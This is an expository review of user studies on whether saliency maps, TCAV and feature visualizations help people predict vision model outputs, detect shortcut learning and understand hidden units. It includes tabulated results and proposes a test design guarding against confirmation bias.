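Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be for people to do this. They used graphs of measurements over time instead of photos so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about the objects. A simulated AI system sorted the graphs into two classes, and a highlight overlapped the part that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the answers for 20 more.

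Participants did worse when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well. Some predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used, so a good score doesn't prove that a person has found the right reason. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, which users of real maps can't count on.

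Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with photos and 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). People studied a network's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new photos. They didn't see maps during the test because they could have read the answer off a map without learning anything about the model. One group studied maps that highlight whatever is eye-catching in a photo and don't depend on the network.

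These are the shares of correct predictions, averaged over three rounds:

| Pictures shown during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

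The husky and wolf network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points. This is strong evidence that maps can help people find a visible shortcut. On the leaves, which most people can't tell apart, the gradient and SmoothGrad raised accuracy by about ten points. The type of explanation accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores on the husky and wolf task, which Colin and colleagues call a medium effect, and 4.2% on the leaf task, which they call a small one.

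No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what to look for. If the network tells the two species apart by their ears, a map that highlights the ears of both doesn't show the viewer how the ears differ. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the earlier example of the bee's thorax.

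Deletion scores were a poor guide to which maps helped people. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The husky task may have been unusually favourable. The background is easy to see, and half of the predictions people studied were wrong, which gave them a reason to look for something odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a less obvious case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training photos. The researchers warned only half of the participants that this might happen.

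| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It was the only method that led participants to reject the faulty model, and it did so only when they had received the warning. The user also has to suspect the right concept in advance.

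Adebayo and colleagues slightly understate the maps' effect when they conclude that no method worked for people who weren't warned. Among these people, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so it did raise some doubts. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a typical participant wouldn't have stopped the faulty model from being used.

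Their earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), had a similar result. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. With gradient maps and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on the background and 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median rating of 3. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

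What viewers can find also depends on which pictures they see, since a map can't highlight a hospital's tag on an X-ray that has no tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected shortcut by drawing maps for pictures that contain the signal and for the class it goes with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all, but it compares the explanations by computer and doesn't test whether people notice the difference.

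### Predicting a hidden unit

The studies above concern a model's output. To understand a hidden unit, people often look at real photos that activate it strongly, or at synthetic images optimised to do so. The synthetic images are supposed to isolate what the unit responds to, whereas photos also contain the rest of the scene.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless found that real photos work better than synthetic images. Participants saw examples for a channel of the network InceptionV1 and chose which of two new photos would activate it more. They were right 92% of the time with real photos, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the chance level of 50% without examples. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ranking. Experts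 did no better than lay people.

Recognising a photo that activates a unit is easier than knowing which part of it is responsible. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photo, each with a different place covered, and asked 323 people which version would activate the unit more. Participants were right 60% of the time from the photo alone and only 66% to 68% of the time when they also saw examples, whether these were real photos, synthetic images or a mixture.

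A newer kind of synthetic image, MACO, may help more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar covering task, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the 174 participants were significantly more likely to choose correctly with MACO than with the older images. But the units tested were class outputs, which are probably easier to recognise than units in the middle of a network.

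The 92% also came from photos at the two extremes of a channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photo task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. With extreme photos, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, they also tested slightly less extreme photos, at about the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

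If a tenth of all photos satisfy the condition "unit 12 is above 3.1", most of them activate the unit less strongly than the photos people already struggled with. This is another reason to check a condition's name against photos that only just satisfy it.

Scores on even the easy version of the task overstate how well people understand a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the photos that activate a unit most with photos from the middle of its range, which carry little information about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could work by elimination, because the task also shows the photos that activate the unit least. If those all show plants, the photo without plants is the better choice, whatever the unit detects.

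Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw example pictures and heatmaps for a hidden feature that a sparse autoencoder had extracted, then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photo. Median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so people can often predict where a feature will be active.

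However, the researchers scored the clicks against heatmaps made by RISE, the same method that had produced the example maps. Participants were therefore predicting another RISE map, which may be wrong about the feature. Scoring the clicks with a different method gave broadly the same ranking of the models.

Confidence was a poor guide to click scores, as participants who described features in words were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score.

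### Guarding against confirmation

A viewer who expects a unit to detect beaks will tend to accept any blob near a beak as confirmation. On an enlarged map from a late layer, one bright square can cover the beak, the eye and the throat, and the viewer will pick the one they expected. Looking at more maps of the same unit doesn't help much if the viewer already has "beak" in mind.

In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw heatmaps for photos with at least two kinds of object and had to say which class the model was focusing on before they learned the correct one. Hiding the answer is one safeguard, because a map that highlights the whole photo might look fine next to the label "dog" but wouldn't help participants choose between the objects.

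In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how sufficient and trustworthy the maps seemed, without knowing which model each map came from. Even with the model hidden, such ratings can show which maps people like, but not whether people learned anything correct from the maps.

A test of a hidden unit's maps can mix in other units' maps for the same photos. For example, if viewers say "beak" for 80% of unit 12's maps but also for 70% of the other units' maps, most of the apparent success comes from the photos and the question. As in the earlier comparison between units, the other units should be active in the same part of the picture.

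Another safeguard is to have people use the name to make predictions. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants first named what a hidden feature responded to and then predicted how strongly it would respond to further images. The study covered only two features, but asking for predictions after the name makes sense because a vague name such as "something on the head" makes the responses hard to predict.

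The same approach would work for "unit 12 is above 3.1". Viewers would study the maps, write down a name for the condition, and then say which new photos satisfy it, without seeing the new photos' maps or activations. Half of the new photos should satisfy the condition, and some should have activations just above or below 3.1. A second group would study the same photos without maps, and a third would study them with another unit's maps. If the first group does no better than the other two, unit 12's maps haven't helped people understand the condition.
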